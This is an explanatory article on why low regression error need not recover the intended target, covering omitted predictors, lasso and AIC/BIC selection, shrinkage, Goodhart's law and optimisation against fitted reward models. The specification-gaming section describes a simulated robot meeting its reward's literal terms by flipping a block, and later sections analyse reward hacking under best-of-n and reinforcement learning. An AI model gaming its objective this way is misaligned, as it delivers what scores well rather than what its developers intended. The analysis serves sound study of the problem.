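# Low Error Without Recovery of the Target in Regression

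## What a regression error measures and what it means to recover the target

Regression is a set of statistical methods for predicting a numerical outcome from one or more inputs, such as a house price from local incomes or a change in cholesterol from the dose of a drug. An analyst collects cases that record both the inputs and the outcome, chooses a type of function, such as a straight line or a neural network, and finds the function of that type whose predictions are closest to the recorded outcomes.

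Some people who fit a regression want only the predictions. Others want a target behind the data, such as the true relationship between input and outcome, a physical law, a causal effect, or a quantity that nobody measured. They usually cannot calculate how far the model is from this target, so they use prediction error, which measures how far the predictions fall from the data, as a proxy. Recovery means that the fitted model agrees with the target itself, by some test other than prediction error alone.

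### A line through twenty points

*Evaluating Statistical Models* (Shalizi, 2019) gives an example in which the true rule is y = 5x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst who does not know that the slope is 5 fits a line through the origin, y = bx, to twenty points. The usual criterion for choosing b is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the observed and predicted y. The slope with the smallest mean squared error on these points is 4.37.

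The fitted slope, 4.37, has a lower error on those points than the true slope because the fit chose it to minimize that error. An error computed on the data used for fitting is a training error. A held-out error is the same average over data not used in the fit. Because Shalizi wrote the rule that generated the data, we can calculate the expected held-out error exactly. For a slope b, it is 1 + (5 − b)²/3. This gives 1 for the true slope and about 1.13 for the fitted slope, so the ranking reverses on new data.

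The reversal gets much worse with a more flexible family. Shalizi draws another twenty points from a noisy parabola and fits polynomials of every degree from 0 to 9. Training error cannot rise with the degree, since any polynomial is also a polynomial of the next degree with a zero coefficient on the extra term. On twenty thousand fresh points, the quadratic does best, and the higher degrees do far worse despite their lower training error, because they fitted accidents of the sample.

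Reports of regressions often quote R² instead, which is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. A perfect fit has an R² of 1. R² is a poor guide to whether the model is right. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 10* gives its large-sample value for a correct straight line as b²V/(b²V + noise variance), where V is the variance of the input. For the true line y = 5x on inputs between 0 and 1, R² is about 0.68. If the inputs run from 0 to 10, the same line with the same noise has an R² of 0.995, although its mean squared error is the same. A wrong model can also have an R² arbitrarily close to 1. R² can fairly rank models of the same outcome on the same data, where it gives the same order as the mean squared error.

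### What the squared error contains

Let Y be the outcome, X the inputs and f any candidate model. Write μ(x) for the average outcome among all cases with input x. This is the regression function, and in the example it is 5x. To see how the error of f relates to μ, Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, adds and subtracts μ inside the square:

(Y − f)² = (Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − f) + (μ − f)²

At any fixed input, μ − f is a constant and Y − μ averages to zero, so the middle term disappears when one takes the average. With E for the average over the whole population, this leaves

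E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − μ(X))²] + E[(μ(X) − f(X))²]

The term (Y − μ)² is noise and is the same for every model, so two models can differ in expected squared error only through their squared distance from the regression function. In the formula 1 + (5 − b)²/3 for the twenty-point example, the 1 comes from the noise and the rest comes from the wrong slope. The derivation does not require X to cause Y or the noise to have a particular distribution.

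So lowering the expected error brings a model closer to μ. To guarantee that a fitted model approaches μ, one needs enough data for training error to approach expected error, and a family of functions that can approximate μ as closely as one likes. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) proves a result of this kind for kernel regression, which typically builds a function from smooth bumps centred on the data points. The expected squared error converges to the lowest possible value for any outcome with finite variance, provided that the kernel can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region and the penalty on complexity shrinks at a suitable rate as data accumulate.

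By the decomposition, the fitted function then also converges to μ. Köhler (2023), in *On the Connection between Lp- and Risk Consistency*, borrows the terms "system imitation" for matching the lowest error and "system identification" for finding the function, which is generally harder. Köhler extends the squared-error result, that imitation implies identification, to a wide class of convex losses, provided that the best function is unique and the outcome's tails are not too heavy. For very heavy-tailed outcomes, statisticians sometimes subtract a fixed baseline from the loss to keep it finite. Köhler shows that under such a shifted loss, the error can approach its minimum while the functions fail to approach the best one.

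Even when every condition holds, low error implies that the model is close to the target only over the inputs sampled. The squared distance is an average weighted by how often each input occurs, so the model's errors in a region with no data don't affect it.

### Four ways the assurance fails

1. The target is not the regression function. Squared error leads to the average outcome at each input, and the user may want something else.
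2. Closeness on average is not the closeness the user needs. A small average distance leaves room for large errors at rare inputs, or in the slope or form of the function.
3. The data or the model family is limited, so the fit stops short of the regression function.
4. Someone uses the score to select or to optimise, and the score stops tracking the target among the candidates that score best.

Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, illustrates the trouble with averages by fitting straight lines to a curve. The outcome is the square root of x plus a little noise. Three batches of inputs, two between roughly 0 and 1 and one between 2 and 3, give three different lines, with R² of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77. A single line fitted to all the points has the highest R², 0.96, but it isn't a good approximation to the curve in any particular region.

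Suppose the true function is 1 + 0.01 sin(100x). A flat line at 1 is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is 0 everywhere, while the true slope swings between −1 and 1. Someone who wanted the rate of change would learn nothing about it from this close fit. Shalizi's *Regression* chapter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, draws twenty points and compares a fitted constant with a fitted sine of the correct form. The constant predicts new data slightly better, with a root mean squared error of 0.54 against 0.55, so even correctly computed held-out error can favour the wrong form.

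A fitted function is random because it depends on which data were sampled. Averaged over possible training sets, a method's squared error at a given input is the noise, plus the square of its bias (how far its average fit lies from μ), plus its variance (how much the fit varies from sample to sample). Accepting some bias lowers the error when the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises, which is why shrinkage, the pull of predictions towards the average, often helps. *Regularised Least-Squares Regression with Infinite-Dimensional Output Space* (2020) similarly splits the error into estimation error, which comes from finite data, and approximation error, which comes from the restrictions on the fitted function. More data reduces only the estimation error. If the model is misspecified, meaning that its family of functions does not contain the true one, even unlimited data will lead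 only to the best member of the family.

### Kinds of target

When the target is the regression function, expected squared error is the right score, subject to the limits above. Other targets need more.

An equation has a form and constants, and people usually want the constants to refer to something real. Shalizi gives an example from astronomy. A model with the Earth at the centre can predict very well where the planets will appear in the sky, and one can use data to estimate how fast Mars goes round the Earth in that model, but the estimate describes nothing real. Sometimes the data cannot determine the constants. If a regression includes both a person's weight in pounds and their mass in kilograms, adding 1 to the coefficient on pounds and subtracting 2.2 from the coefficient on kilograms leaves every prediction unchanged. This is a small example of underspecification, in which many models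 have equal held-out error but differ in other ways that matter.

A causal effect is the change in the outcome when somebody changes the input. Shalizi simulates an outcome equal to X + Z plus slight noise, where the analyst sees X but not Z. Raising X by one unit while holding Z fixed raises the outcome by exactly 1. But X and Z have a correlation of 0.1, so Z tends to be higher when X is higher, and the regression function of the outcome on X alone has slope 1.1. A model with that slope recovers the regression function perfectly but not the causal effect. In Shalizi's samples of a hundred points, the fitted slope is 1.2. It drops to 0.79 when the correlation between X and Z changes to −0.1, a change barely visible in a plot.

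More data does not close this gap. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) reports that, in a partly simulated dataset on university admissions, ordinary least squares, the standard fit by squared error, does not converge to the true causal relationship between applicants' features and their outcomes. An instrumental-variable method does converge to it, because it uses variation in the features that is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome.

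The target can also be a quantity that the dataset never contained. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer on which items in a medical record predict a later stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injury and colonoscopy, made no sense as risk factors. The data recorded billing codes rather than strokes themselves. Those codes exist only for patients who saw a doctor and had the tests, so the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care. Mismeasured inputs cause a related problem. Studies of school performance sometimes rely on children's guesses of their family's income, and such noise tends to pull the fitted slope towards zero. The flattened slope is correct for predicting performance from those guesses, but wrong for estimating the effect of income.

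These goals can also conflict. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) considers a decision-maker who scores people with a linear rule and might want accurate predictions, coefficients close to the true ones, or better outcomes for the people scored. It gives a toy example in which no single rule achieves all three.

### Goodhart's law

Pressure on a score can also weaken its relationship to the quantity it stands in for. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had steered by measures with a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her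 "target" is the proxy, the score under pressure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, place overfitting under the law. The goal is low error on unseen data, the proxy is error on the training sample, and the fit pushes the proxy as far as it will go. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal come apart:

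- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects the noise in it. Of ten polynomials, the one with the lowest training error owes part of its rank to luck.
- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An analyst fits a low-degree polynomial where the higher-order terms are negligible, then uses it to choose inputs so large that those terms dominate.
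- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A hospital that cancelled colonoscopies because a regression tied them to stroke would lower its predicted strokes and prevent none.
- Adversarial: other people pursue their own goals in response to the proxy. Borrowers who know a lender's scoring regression adjust their inputs to raise their scores, without becoming likelier to repay.

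Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so they can arise on a fixed dataset. Causal effects require someone to act on the model, and adversarial effects require people to react to it.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models an adversarial case of regression. A statistician fits a linear model to clean data and publishes it. Each person then shifts an input by a, at a cost of ca²/2, to raise their own prediction. If the input's coefficient is b, the shift that maximizes the gain in prediction minus this cost is b/c, and it inflates the prediction by b²/c. This happens even if every coefficient is correct. Because the inflation is the same for everyone in this version of the model, the statistician can cancel it by lowering the intercept.

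How much damage selection does depends on the noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades very slowly. If the discrepancy has much heavier tails than the goal, the correlation can turn negative, and further optimisation does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the opposite case "benign", because the goal has the heavier tail and optimising the proxy remains useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that the four mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, but that a proxy needs validation under the selection and interventions it will guide.

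Goodhart's law in this strict sense does not cover every case where the error is low but the target is not recovered. In the example with the hidden Z, optimisation did not break any relationship, and the slope of 1.1 was never the causal effect.

### Specification gaming

Research on artificial agents has a related term, specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without producing the outcome its designer intended. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

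The word "gaming" applies to regression only by analogy, because an ordinary fitting procedure has no intent. Fitting a straight line by least squares, for example, amounts to solving a set of linear equations, which involves no choice between a loophole and the intended solution. The analogy still helps locate the fault. When a model fitted to billing codes fails to identify strokes, the label needs to change, since a better optimiser would only fit the billing codes more closely.

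## When minimising squared error provably misses the target

The stroke model went wrong because billing codes were the wrong label. Minimising squared error can miss the target even when the label is correct and the optimiser finds the exact minimum. Statisticians have proved this for several kinds of target, each under stated conditions.

### Leaving out a real predictor

Suppose Y = x₁ + 0.6x₂ + noise, where the noise has variance 4. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An analyst has 50 observations and can regress Y on both inputs, which is the true form, or on x₁ alone.

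We can compare the two models by their expected squared error on new outcomes at the same 50 inputs. The noise contributes 4 to this error for any model. Each estimated coefficient adds the noise variance divided by the sample size, 4/50 = 0.08. Leaving out x₂ adds little bias, because x₁ can reproduce most of x₂. The part it cannot reproduce has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the bias adds 0.6² × 0.19 = 0.068.

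- Both inputs: 4 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 4.160
- x₁ alone: 4 + 0.08 + 0.068 = 4.148

The wrong model, which omits x₂, predicts better, but its coefficient on x₁ averages 1.54 across samples when the true value is 1. Because x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the coefficient on x₁ includes part of the effect of x₂. In general, the bias equals the true coefficient on the omitted input times the slope from regressing the omitted input on the kept one. Here the bias is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

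Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, derives the two errors for any pair of predictors and quotes a general condition from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007). Leaving out q predictors lowers the expected error when q times the noise variance exceeds a sum of squares over the observations. The squared terms are the parts of the omitted predictors' contribution that the kept predictors cannot reproduce. In the example, q times the noise variance is 4 and the sum is 50 × 0.0684 = 3.42, so the condition holds. For a single omitted predictor, the condition is that its true coefficient is smaller than its standard error in the full model, here 0.6 against 0.65. The condition is more likely to hold when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the predictors are highly correlated, or the sample is small.

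The wrong model loses its advantage at 59 observations, when the sum of squares passes 4 and the true model begins to predict better. At 50 observations, the wrong model's estimate of the x₁ coefficient even has a slightly lower mean squared error, 0.37 against 0.42, because the true model's estimate varies so much from sample to sample. But taking the wrong model's coefficient and standard error at face value is misleading, because its 95% confidence interval contains the true value of 1 only about half the time. If the analyst keeps using that model as data accumulate, the estimate converges to 1.54. If nobody recorded x₂, the analyst can't fit the true model for comparison, which is the problem of confounding.

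### Tuning the lasso for prediction

An analyst with hundreds of candidate predictors often wants to know which ones belong in the model. The lasso, a popular tool for this, minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets some to exactly zero, so the fit also selects variables. The analyst usually chooses λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest.

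Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, analyse a case with two predictors where only x₁ matters and its true coefficient is positive. Ordinary least squares gives estimates that miss the true coefficients by δ₁ and δ₂. The lasso moves both estimates towards zero by the same amount, γ, and stops each one at zero. To bring the x₁ coefficient back to its true value, γ should equal δ₁. To remove x₂, γ must be at least |δ₂|. One value of γ can do both only if δ₁ ≥ |δ₂|. Otherwise, any penalty heavy enough to remove x₂ leaves the x₁ coefficient too small, and a lighter penalty that leaves x₂ with a small nonzero coefficient predicts better.

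If the predictors are uncorrelated, the pair (δ₁, δ₂) is equally likely to point in any direction, and the condition δ₁ ≥ |δ₂| covers a quarter of the directions. So the lasso with the best-predicting penalty finds the right model with probability 1/4. More data shrink δ₁ and δ₂ in the same proportion, so the probability stays the same. Leng and colleagues show that it is also 1/4 when the two predictors are correlated. With d uncorrelated predictors of which one is real, the probability is 1/(2d), or one in twenty for ten predictors.

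Their simulations, with true coefficients of 1 and 0 and up to 4,000 observations, agree with the theory. The lasso picked the right variables in 16% to 27% of datasets, depending on the sample size and the correlation, even though its squared error in the same runs was about half that of ordinary least squares.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, prove a stronger failure for many variables. In their example, the number of candidate variables grows with the sample size, no faster than some power of it, and all the variables are independent except for one pair with correlation s. The lasso is used to predict one member of the pair from all the other variables, so the correct model contains only its partner. When the penalty is chosen to minimise expected error on new data, the probability that the lasso selects the wrong set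 of variables tends to 1.

The core of the proof is a short calculation. Suppose the lasso has kept only the partner, with a coefficient τ that the penalty has pulled below its true value s. Now lower the penalty just past the point where the first irrelevant variable enters. The partner's coefficient rises by some small amount δ, and the irrelevant variable gets a coefficient of the same size. The expected squared error changes by

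(s − τ − δ)² + δ² − (s − τ)² = −2(s − τ)δ + 2δ²

For small enough δ this is negative, so including the irrelevant variable always reduces the squared error. The argument fails only if τ is at least s. That would require the partner to have a larger chance correlation with the noise than any irrelevant variable does, which becomes very unlikely as the number of candidates grows.

An analyst has to estimate the best-predicting penalty, and the estimate from cross-validation might recover the relevant variables by accident. Lyu, Tai and colleagues (2023) rule this out in *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* by proving that the cross-validated penalty converges to the best-predicting one. They also prove that the failure occurs under general patterns of correlation, provided that the number of relevant variables is at most on the order of the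 logarithm of the number of candidates.

The lasso itself can recover the right set of variables with a heavier penalty. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that it does so with probability approaching 1 if the penalty declines more slowly as the sample grows, the relevant variables are few, their effects are not too small, and the irrelevant variables do not resemble the relevant ones too closely.

All of these results use a strict definition of recovery, under which selecting a single irrelevant variable with a tiny coefficient counts as a failure. For a fixed set of candidates, the lasso coefficients can still converge to the true ones, including those that are zero, while the selected set stays wrong. This may matter little to someone who wants the sizes of the effects, but it could badly mislead someone who reads the selected variables as a list of genes involved in a disease.

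### Why AIC and BIC disagree

Two older criteria for choosing among models make the conflict easier to see. Each takes the sum of squared residuals on the training data and adds a charge for every fitted coefficient. With a known noise variance σ², d coefficients and n observations, they are

- Akaike information criterion (AIC): residual sum of squares + 2dσ²
- Bayesian information criterion (BIC): residual sum of squares + dσ² log n

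The AIC penalty corrects the training sum of squares, which underestimates prediction error. By fitting noise, each coefficient lowers the training sum of squares by σ² on average and raises the expected sum of squares on new outcomes by σ². Adding 2σ² per coefficient therefore makes the training sum of squares an unbiased estimate of prediction error. The BIC penalty comes instead from approximating the probability that each model is the true one given the data.

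Adding one irrelevant variable to a correct model reduces the residual sum of squares by σ² times the square of a standard normal variable. AIC favours the larger model whenever that square exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time at every sample size. Under BIC the threshold is log n, so the probability is about 5% at 50 observations and below 1% at 1,000. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) gives the general result that BIC eventually selects the smallest model that contains the truth, while the chance that AIC picks one that is too large does not fall to zero. Statisticians call a selection method consistent if its probability of picking the true model tends to 1.

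Consistent model selection increases worst-case prediction error. If a variable belongs in the model but its coefficient is slightly less than √(log n) standard errors from zero, BIC will often drop it. Dropping it adds nearly σ² log n / n to the squared error, while keeping it would add only σ²/n. With the worst-case coefficient at each sample size, BIC therefore misses the best achievable rate by a factor of log n, while AIC stays within a constant factor of that rate.

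Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proves that any consistent selection method must estimate the regression function at a worse than optimal worst-case rate, and that Bayesian model averaging does not achieve the optimal rate either. In the example, a consistent method's rate is worse because the threshold, measured in standard errors, must rise without limit for the chance of admitting an irrelevant variable to fall to zero. However slowly it rises, some nonzero coefficients lie just below it, and the squared error from dropping them eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of σ²/n.

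In practice the conflict can be small. Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, analyse a consistent method that misses the best rate only by a factor of about log log n, which is 2.6 at a million observations. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, describe a "bridge criterion" that is consistent when one of the candidates is true and, as data accumulate, predicts as well as the best candidate whether or not one is true. This doesn't contradict Yang's theorem, because the bridge criterion's guarantee holds for one fixed truth as the sample grows, while the theorem concerns the worst case when the truth can vary with the sample size.

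Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a criterion will choose the true model in a particular sample. In the example with x₁ and x₂, both predictors belong in the true model, but at 50 observations AIC would keep x₂ about 32% of the time and BIC about 15%. BIC picks the wrong model more often here, even though it is the consistent criterion, because the sample is too small to detect the effect of x₂ reliably.

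### Shrinkage

Squared error also affects how much the predictions vary. Let the outcome have mean 0 and variance 1, and let a forecast with mean 0 have standard deviation s and correlation r with the outcome. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, write the expected squared error as

s² + 1 − 2rs = (s − r)² + 1 − r²

For a given correlation, the error is lowest when s = r. Unless the forecast is perfect, r is below 1, so the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes do. If r = 0.6, the lowest error is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A forecast with the same correlation and realistic variability, s = 1, has an error of 0.80. A forecaster who starts with the second forecast can cut the error by a fifth by multiplying every value by 0.6, without learning anything new about the outcome.

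The slope of the forecast on the true outcome is their covariance, rs, divided by the outcome's variance, 1. Error is lowest when s = r, which makes the slope r², or 0.36 in the example. When the true outcome is two standard deviations above average, the forecast is on average only 0.72 above. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) derives the same result for ordinary least squares with any number of predictors, where the slope equals R², so the model systematically underpredicts high outcomes and overpredicts low ones.

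Lee and Chen propose constraining this slope to 1 when fitting. This increases the squared error by an amount that can be calculated from its formula. A slope of 1 requires rs = 1, so for r = 0.6 the forecasts must have a standard deviation of 1.67, which is larger than that of the outcomes.

| Forecast, with r = 0.6 | Standard deviation | Squared error | Slope on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
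| Lowest squared error | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Realistic variability | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Slope of 1 on the truth | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.00 |

Removing this bias raises the squared error above that of always forecasting the average, so an analyst should impose the constraint only when the later use requires it.

Whether shrinkage is a failure depends on the target. The slope of the outcome on the forecast is r/s, which equals 1 when the error is lowest. Outcomes that follow a forecast of 0.72 then average 0.72, as they should when the target is the regression function. But treating the forecasts as outcomes makes extremes look far too rare. With normal distributions, an outcome more than two standard deviations above average occurs about once in 44 cases, while the lowest-error forecast reaches that level about once in 2,300. Blurred weather forecasts and weakened effect estimates in later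 studies have the same origin.

### Small errors and wrong slopes

Sometimes the target is a rate of change, such as the extra yield from a little more fertiliser. A flat line can fit a slightly rippled curve closely and still get its slope wrong. Without further assumptions, even an arbitrarily small squared error does not guarantee an accurate slope.

Suppose f is any smooth function and the fitted model is f(x) + sin(n²x)/n. The model differs from f by at most 1/n, and over whole cycles its mean squared distance from f is 1/(2n²). Both go to zero as n grows. But the derivative of the added term is n cos(n²x), so the error in the slope swings between −n and n. Increasing n from 10 to 100 reduces the mean squared distance from 0.005 to 0.00005 and raises the largest slope error from 10 to 100. Therefore no bound on the squared error, however small, implies a bound on the slope error for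 all functions.

Detecting such a ripple takes many held-out points. With a noise variance of 1 and n = 10, the expected gap in error between f and the rippled model reaches two standard errors at about 3,200 points. At n = 100, it takes about 320,000 points, even though the error in the slope is ten times as large.

An assumption about smoothness restores a guarantee. Let g be the difference between the model and the truth. Suppose that g is never larger than ε in size and its second derivative is never larger than M. Over a step of length h, the average slope of g is at most 2ε/h, and the slope at the start of the step can differ from that average by at most Mh/2. Choosing h = 2√(ε/M) to minimise the sum gives

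|slope error| ≤ 2√(εM)

With ε = 0.01 and M = 1, the slope is off by at most 0.2, as long as the range of inputs has room for a step of that length. The analyst has to get M from knowledge of the problem or from a restriction on the fitted function, because squared error on the data does not determine it. The bound also needs a limit on the largest error, which a small average error does not guarantee.

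### The best approximation in a wrong family

If the model is misspecified, the best member of the family depends on how one measures distance from the regression function μ. Minimising squared error selects the member with the smallest average squared distance from μ. A user may care more about the average absolute distance, for example when the predictions are expected rewards and the loss from a bad choice grows in proportion to the error.

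Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, show how far apart the two can be, using a family of only two functions. The outcome is always 0. An input b occurs with probability p, and an input a occurs the rest of the time. The "spike" function predicts 0 at a and 1 at b. The "flat" function predicts √p/2 everywhere. With p = 0.01, the errors are:

| Function | Average absolute error | Mean squared error |
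|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Flat | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Least squares picks the flat function, whose average absolute error is five times the best available. With p = 0.0001 the ratio is fifty, and it grows without limit as p falls. The example has no noise, so more data only makes it more likely that least squares picks the flat function. Li and colleagues also prove that, when outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the absolute error of least squares is at most the square root of the best available absolute error, plus a term that vanishes with more data.

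Minimising the average absolute residual is not a general solution, because it estimates the median. If an outcome is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, the average is 0.3 but the median is 0. The analyst needs a method that estimates the average outcome, μ, but measures error as the absolute distance from it, and nobody can compute that distance directly without knowing μ.

Sign betting, a procedure that Baraud and Maillard introduced in 2025 and that Li and colleagues named, gets round this by comparing the candidates in pairs. To test a candidate f against a challenger h, compute

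T(f, h) = average of (Y − f(X)) × sign(h(X) − f(X))

The sign is +1 where the challenger h lies above the candidate f and −1 where it lies below, so it serves as a bet on which side of f the outcome will fall. T is large when outcomes tend to fall on the same side of f as h. The procedure finds each candidate's largest T against any challenger in the family and selects the candidate for which this value is smallest. In the example with p = 0.01, T is 0.01 for the spike against the flat function and 0.049 for the flat function against the spike, so sign betting selects the spike.

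The guarantee follows in three steps, stated here for unlimited data:

1. No challenger can win more from f than the average absolute distance between f and μ, because the noise averages to zero and each bet can win at most the size of the gap.
2. T(f, h) + T(h, f) equals the average absolute distance between f and h. The outcomes cancel in the sum and leave only the gap between the two functions.
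3. Let e be the error of the best candidate. By step 1 its worst result is at most e. The selected candidate has the smallest worst result, so its own is at most e too. By step 2 the two candidates are at most 2e apart, and the selected one is therefore at most 3e from μ.

With a finite sample and a finite family, there is an extra term that shrinks as the sample grows. Li and colleagues prove that no method that must return a member of the family can guarantee a factor smaller than 3 for every distribution, even when the family has only two members.

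The factor of 3 is a worst case, and in some misspecified problems sign betting reaches the best available error. Least squares can still be the better choice. Many users would prefer the flat function because it is never off by more than 0.05, while the spike is off by 1 whenever b occurs. If the user only wanted to classify outcomes by whether the prediction exceeds 1/2, the flat function would be right every time and the spike would be wrong at b. Sign betting is the better choice when the user needs a small average absolute distance.

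### How often the conditions hold

A proof does not establish how many real problems meet its conditions. The condition for shrinkage almost always holds, since few outcomes are perfectly predictable, and an analyst can estimate how strongly it holds from the held-out R². The omitted-predictor result depends on the size of a true coefficient relative to its standard error. An analyst who has recorded the predictor can estimate that ratio, but only roughly, because the result applies exactly when the coefficient is hard to estimate.

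The theorems about selecting variables assume that one of the candidate models is true. Zhang and colleagues concede that this is rare outside well-controlled physical and chemical studies, but argue that the theory can still be a useful guide when one candidate is close enough to the truth for the sample at hand. The rippled model and the two-function family were constructed to show that a guarantee is impossible. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular learning method produces such ripples, or whether a particular family forces such a choice.

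Little direct evidence shows how often models that predict better also recover the target better. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) reaches the conclusion in its title for Bayesian generalized linear models that are "causally consistent", meaning that their predictors fit the causal structure behind the data. It identifies no other work on the question that goes beyond textbook examples, in which a causally wrong model predicts better but recovers its parameters badly. An analyst who does not know the causal structure cannot tell which case applies.

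## Optimising against a fitted predictor

Some people use a regression model to search for the input with the highest predicted value, such as the molecule with the greatest predicted potency. The fitted model then serves as the objective, and an error at a single input can ruin the result if the search finds that input.

In AI the main example is the reward model. Developers want a language model to give good answers, but paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. They instead collect some human judgements, usually comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to fit a reward model that scores any answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

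### Why a low average error protects so little

Let e(x) be the score of option x minus its true value. The analyst measures the error on options drawn from a base distribution p, such as the answers of the original language model. The optimiser picks options with a different distribution q. Write w = q/p for how many times likelier the optimiser has made each option. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error among the optimiser's choices:

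E_q[e] = E_p[w·e] ≤ √E_p[w²] × √E_p[e²]

The last factor is the root mean squared error on the base distribution. The factor before it equals 1 when the optimiser's choices resemble the base distribution and grows as they depart from that distribution.

Suppose there are 10,000 options with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model scores all of them correctly except one worthless option, which it overrates by 1.5. The root mean squared error is √(1.5²/10,000) = 0.015, and R² is 0.997. A random check of 500 options would miss the mistake 95% of the time. But a maximiser picks the worthless option, because no other option scores above 1. Maximising makes that option 10,000 times more likely to be chosen than random sampling does, so the factor is √10,000 = 100 and the bound is 100 × 0.015 = 1.5, which is exactly the model's error on the chosen option.

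A weaker search does better. The table shows best-of-n sampling from the same options, drawn with replacement.

| n | Chance of drawing the overrated option | Average score of the choice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.32 | 0.37 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method using only the scores and the base distribution can avoid the bound in general. For any such method, there is a case in which it falls short of some better policy by at least a quarter of the root mean squared error times the factor for that policy.

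Keeping the search distribution q close to the base distribution p limits the possible gain in score as well as the possible error. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far q departs from p, and the bound on error scales with √(1 + χ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the score and shows that its average can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. A large gain therefore requires a large χ², which also allows large errors.

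### The optimiser's curse

A search can disappoint even without a gross mistake. Suppose that score s equals value v plus independent noise, and that both are normal. The value has mean m and variance V, and the noise has mean 0 and variance N. Let k = V/(V + N). The quantity v − m − k(s − m) has zero covariance with s, since the covariance of v and s is V and k times the variance of s is also V. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so this quantity averages zero at every score. Therefore

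E[v | s] = m + (s − m) × V/(V + N)

Suppose each option's score is its true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An option's expected value given its score is then half the score. The highest-scoring of 10,000 such options has an average score of about 5.4 and an average value of about 2.7. Its score therefore overstates its value by about 2.7 on average, even though the noise averages zero over all the options. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

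Shrinking the scores by k corrects the forecast without changing the ranking, so the top-scoring option remains the best choice. The curse comes from noise in the fitted model, so a model that matched the regression function exactly would not need this correction.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassurance about ranking depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If one option has value 1, another has value 0, and the noise is standard normal, the better option is about 15,000 times as likely to score above 10. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, a power-law tail, the better option is only 37% more likely to score above 10, and 0.3% more likely to score above 1,000. Selecting options that score above 1,000 is then almost the same as selecting at random.

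El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a power-law error, the average goal first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back towards 1/2, its average without selection. With an exponential error, a borderline case, the average goal levels off as selection gets stricter. If the goal has a power-law tail heavier than the error's, its correlation with the proxy among the top scorers approaches 1.

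Their rule of thumb from the power-law case is that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not apply to every heavy-tailed error. In their example with a power-law goal and an even heavier-tailed error, selection became harmful only at about one option in four million.

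In all these cases, "harm" means losing earlier gains. If the error is independent of the value, a more valuable option is always at least as likely to have a predicted value above a given threshold, so selecting from the options above it cannot do worse on average than picking at random.

### When the error depends on the value

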